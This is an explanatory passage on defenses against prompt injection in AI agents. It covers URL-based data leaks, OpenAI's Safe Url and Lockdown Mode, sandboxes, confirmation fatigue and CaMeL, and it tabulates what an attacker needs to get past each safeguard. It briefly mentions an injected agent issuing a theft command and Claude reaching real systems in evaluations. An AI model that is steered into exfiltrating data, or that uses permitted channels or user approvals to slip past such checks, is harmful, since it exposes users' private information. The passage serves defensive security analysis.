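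Sinks are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a web page sends its full address to the website, and that websites commonly log these addresses. An address can contain a person's name or account number, so an agent can leak data just by following a link or loading an image.

OpenAI designed its Safe Url safeguard to detect when an action would send a third party information that ChatGPT learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and looks for another way to do the task. OpenAI applies the same check to searches and to page visits in its browser.

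With the work email about a compliance system, Safe Url only has to detect that an employee's details are about to leave the conversation, no matter how polite or official the email sounds. OpenAI has described the mechanism but has not said how often it misses a leak or interrupts a legitimate task.

The check also can't prevent harm that stays inside the conversation. If a planted opinion persuades an agent to recommend selling a stock, no secret is sent out. OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available to personal accounts in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the setting restricts outgoing requests but does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, where they can still make its answers wrong.

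### Sandboxes and confirmation

Malware analysts use sandboxes mainly to observe programs. A sandbox can also restrict what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. The small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent. In the ReadSecBench experiments, a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic stopped a theft after the agent had issued the command that would have carried it out.

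Coding agents usually need some internet access, if only to download packages, so blocking all of it would stop most installations. A list of permitted websites helps only if an attacker can't receive data through any of them. The sandbox also has to be set up correctly, which it wasn't in the evaluations where Claude reached real systems.

Many of these designs ask the user to decide difficult cases, and the user may not look closely. CaMeL's developers list "user fatigue" among its limitations, and Willison describes people falling into a state where they say yes to everything. He cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, as evidence that this can happen to anyone. One incident can't show how common the problem is. The rapid rise in device-code attacks on Microsoft accounts is stronger evidence, because those attacks work only if victims approve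 a stranger's access.

Approving prompts out of habit is reasonable in most cases. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one prompt in 10,000 results from an attack. The user will see a malicious prompt about once every 250 days. Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly every prompt, so a high approval rate would not prove carelessness. But a user who has never had a reason to refuse is unlikely to read the next prompt carefully.

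Asking users for confirmation less often should help, and so should showing them what they are approving. If an attacker has presented an action as a compliance check, a prompt to continue with the compliance check only gives the user the attacker's description. Users can judge the action better if the prompt shows an employee's home address and the unfamiliar website about to receive it.

### Whether this only moves the problem

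Attackers can adapt to these checks, as they did to filters. They can steal a credential, as with the signed malware, or do harm with actions that the safeguard permits, as with the fake cookie notices.

Safeguards that check origin are still partly vulnerable to imitation. A certificate authority decides whether an applicant is real by looking at documents and names, and attackers imitate those too. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of certificates, each group obtained by one holder under the same name or slightly different ones, sometimes by swapping letters that look alike. If the authority revokes one certificate, the others keep working.

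The move still changes what an attack costs.

| What the safeguard checks | What the attacker needs | What the honest user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | A rewrite, often at no cost | Messages lost to false alarms |
| Email signature | A domain of their own, or a trusted service that will sign their text | Almost nothing, once the sender has set it up |
| Software signature | A stolen key or a convincing identity | The time and money to get a certificate |
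| CaMeL's fixed plan | A harmful result from steps already in the plan | Many completed tasks, and some confirmations |
| Information leaving a conversation | A channel the check misses, or the user's approval | An occasional interruption |
| Sandbox limits | Harm that is possible inside the sandbox, or a permitted connection | Tasks that need outside access |
| User confirmation | One careless approval | Attention at every prompt |

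Fox Tempest's prices are the best evidence that an origin check can be expensive to beat. Criminals would not pay thousands of dollars for signatures if unsigned malware worked as well. Microsoft compares these prices with those of another criminal service, which rented out computers for as little as $24 a month. But the price deters some attackers more than others. A $7,500 signature that helps infect 500 computers costs $15 per computer. A ransomware group can easily afford that, but someone stealing a few passwords may not be able to.

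A stolen identity can also be revoked, unlike a friendly tone or an invoice number. Revoking one certificate can invalidate every file signed with it, and one certificate in Zhao and colleagues' data had signed 2,089 malware samples. This advantage depends on issuers acting quickly, though, and that certificate, issued in 2013, had still not been revoked.

Limits on permission and effect reduce the damage from attacks rather than the number of attacks. An attacker who fools the quarantined model in CaMeL may get a document sent to the wrong address, if the policies allow it, but can't delete the user's files. Similarly, if the refund limit in OpenAI's comparison is $50, 20 successful lies cost the company at most $1,000.

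The more often honest users need the restricted action, the more such limits hinder them. Hardly anyone installing software needs to send a private file to a stranger, so a rule against it would hinder few people. But a rule against breaking into servers would stop penetration testers from doing their jobs.
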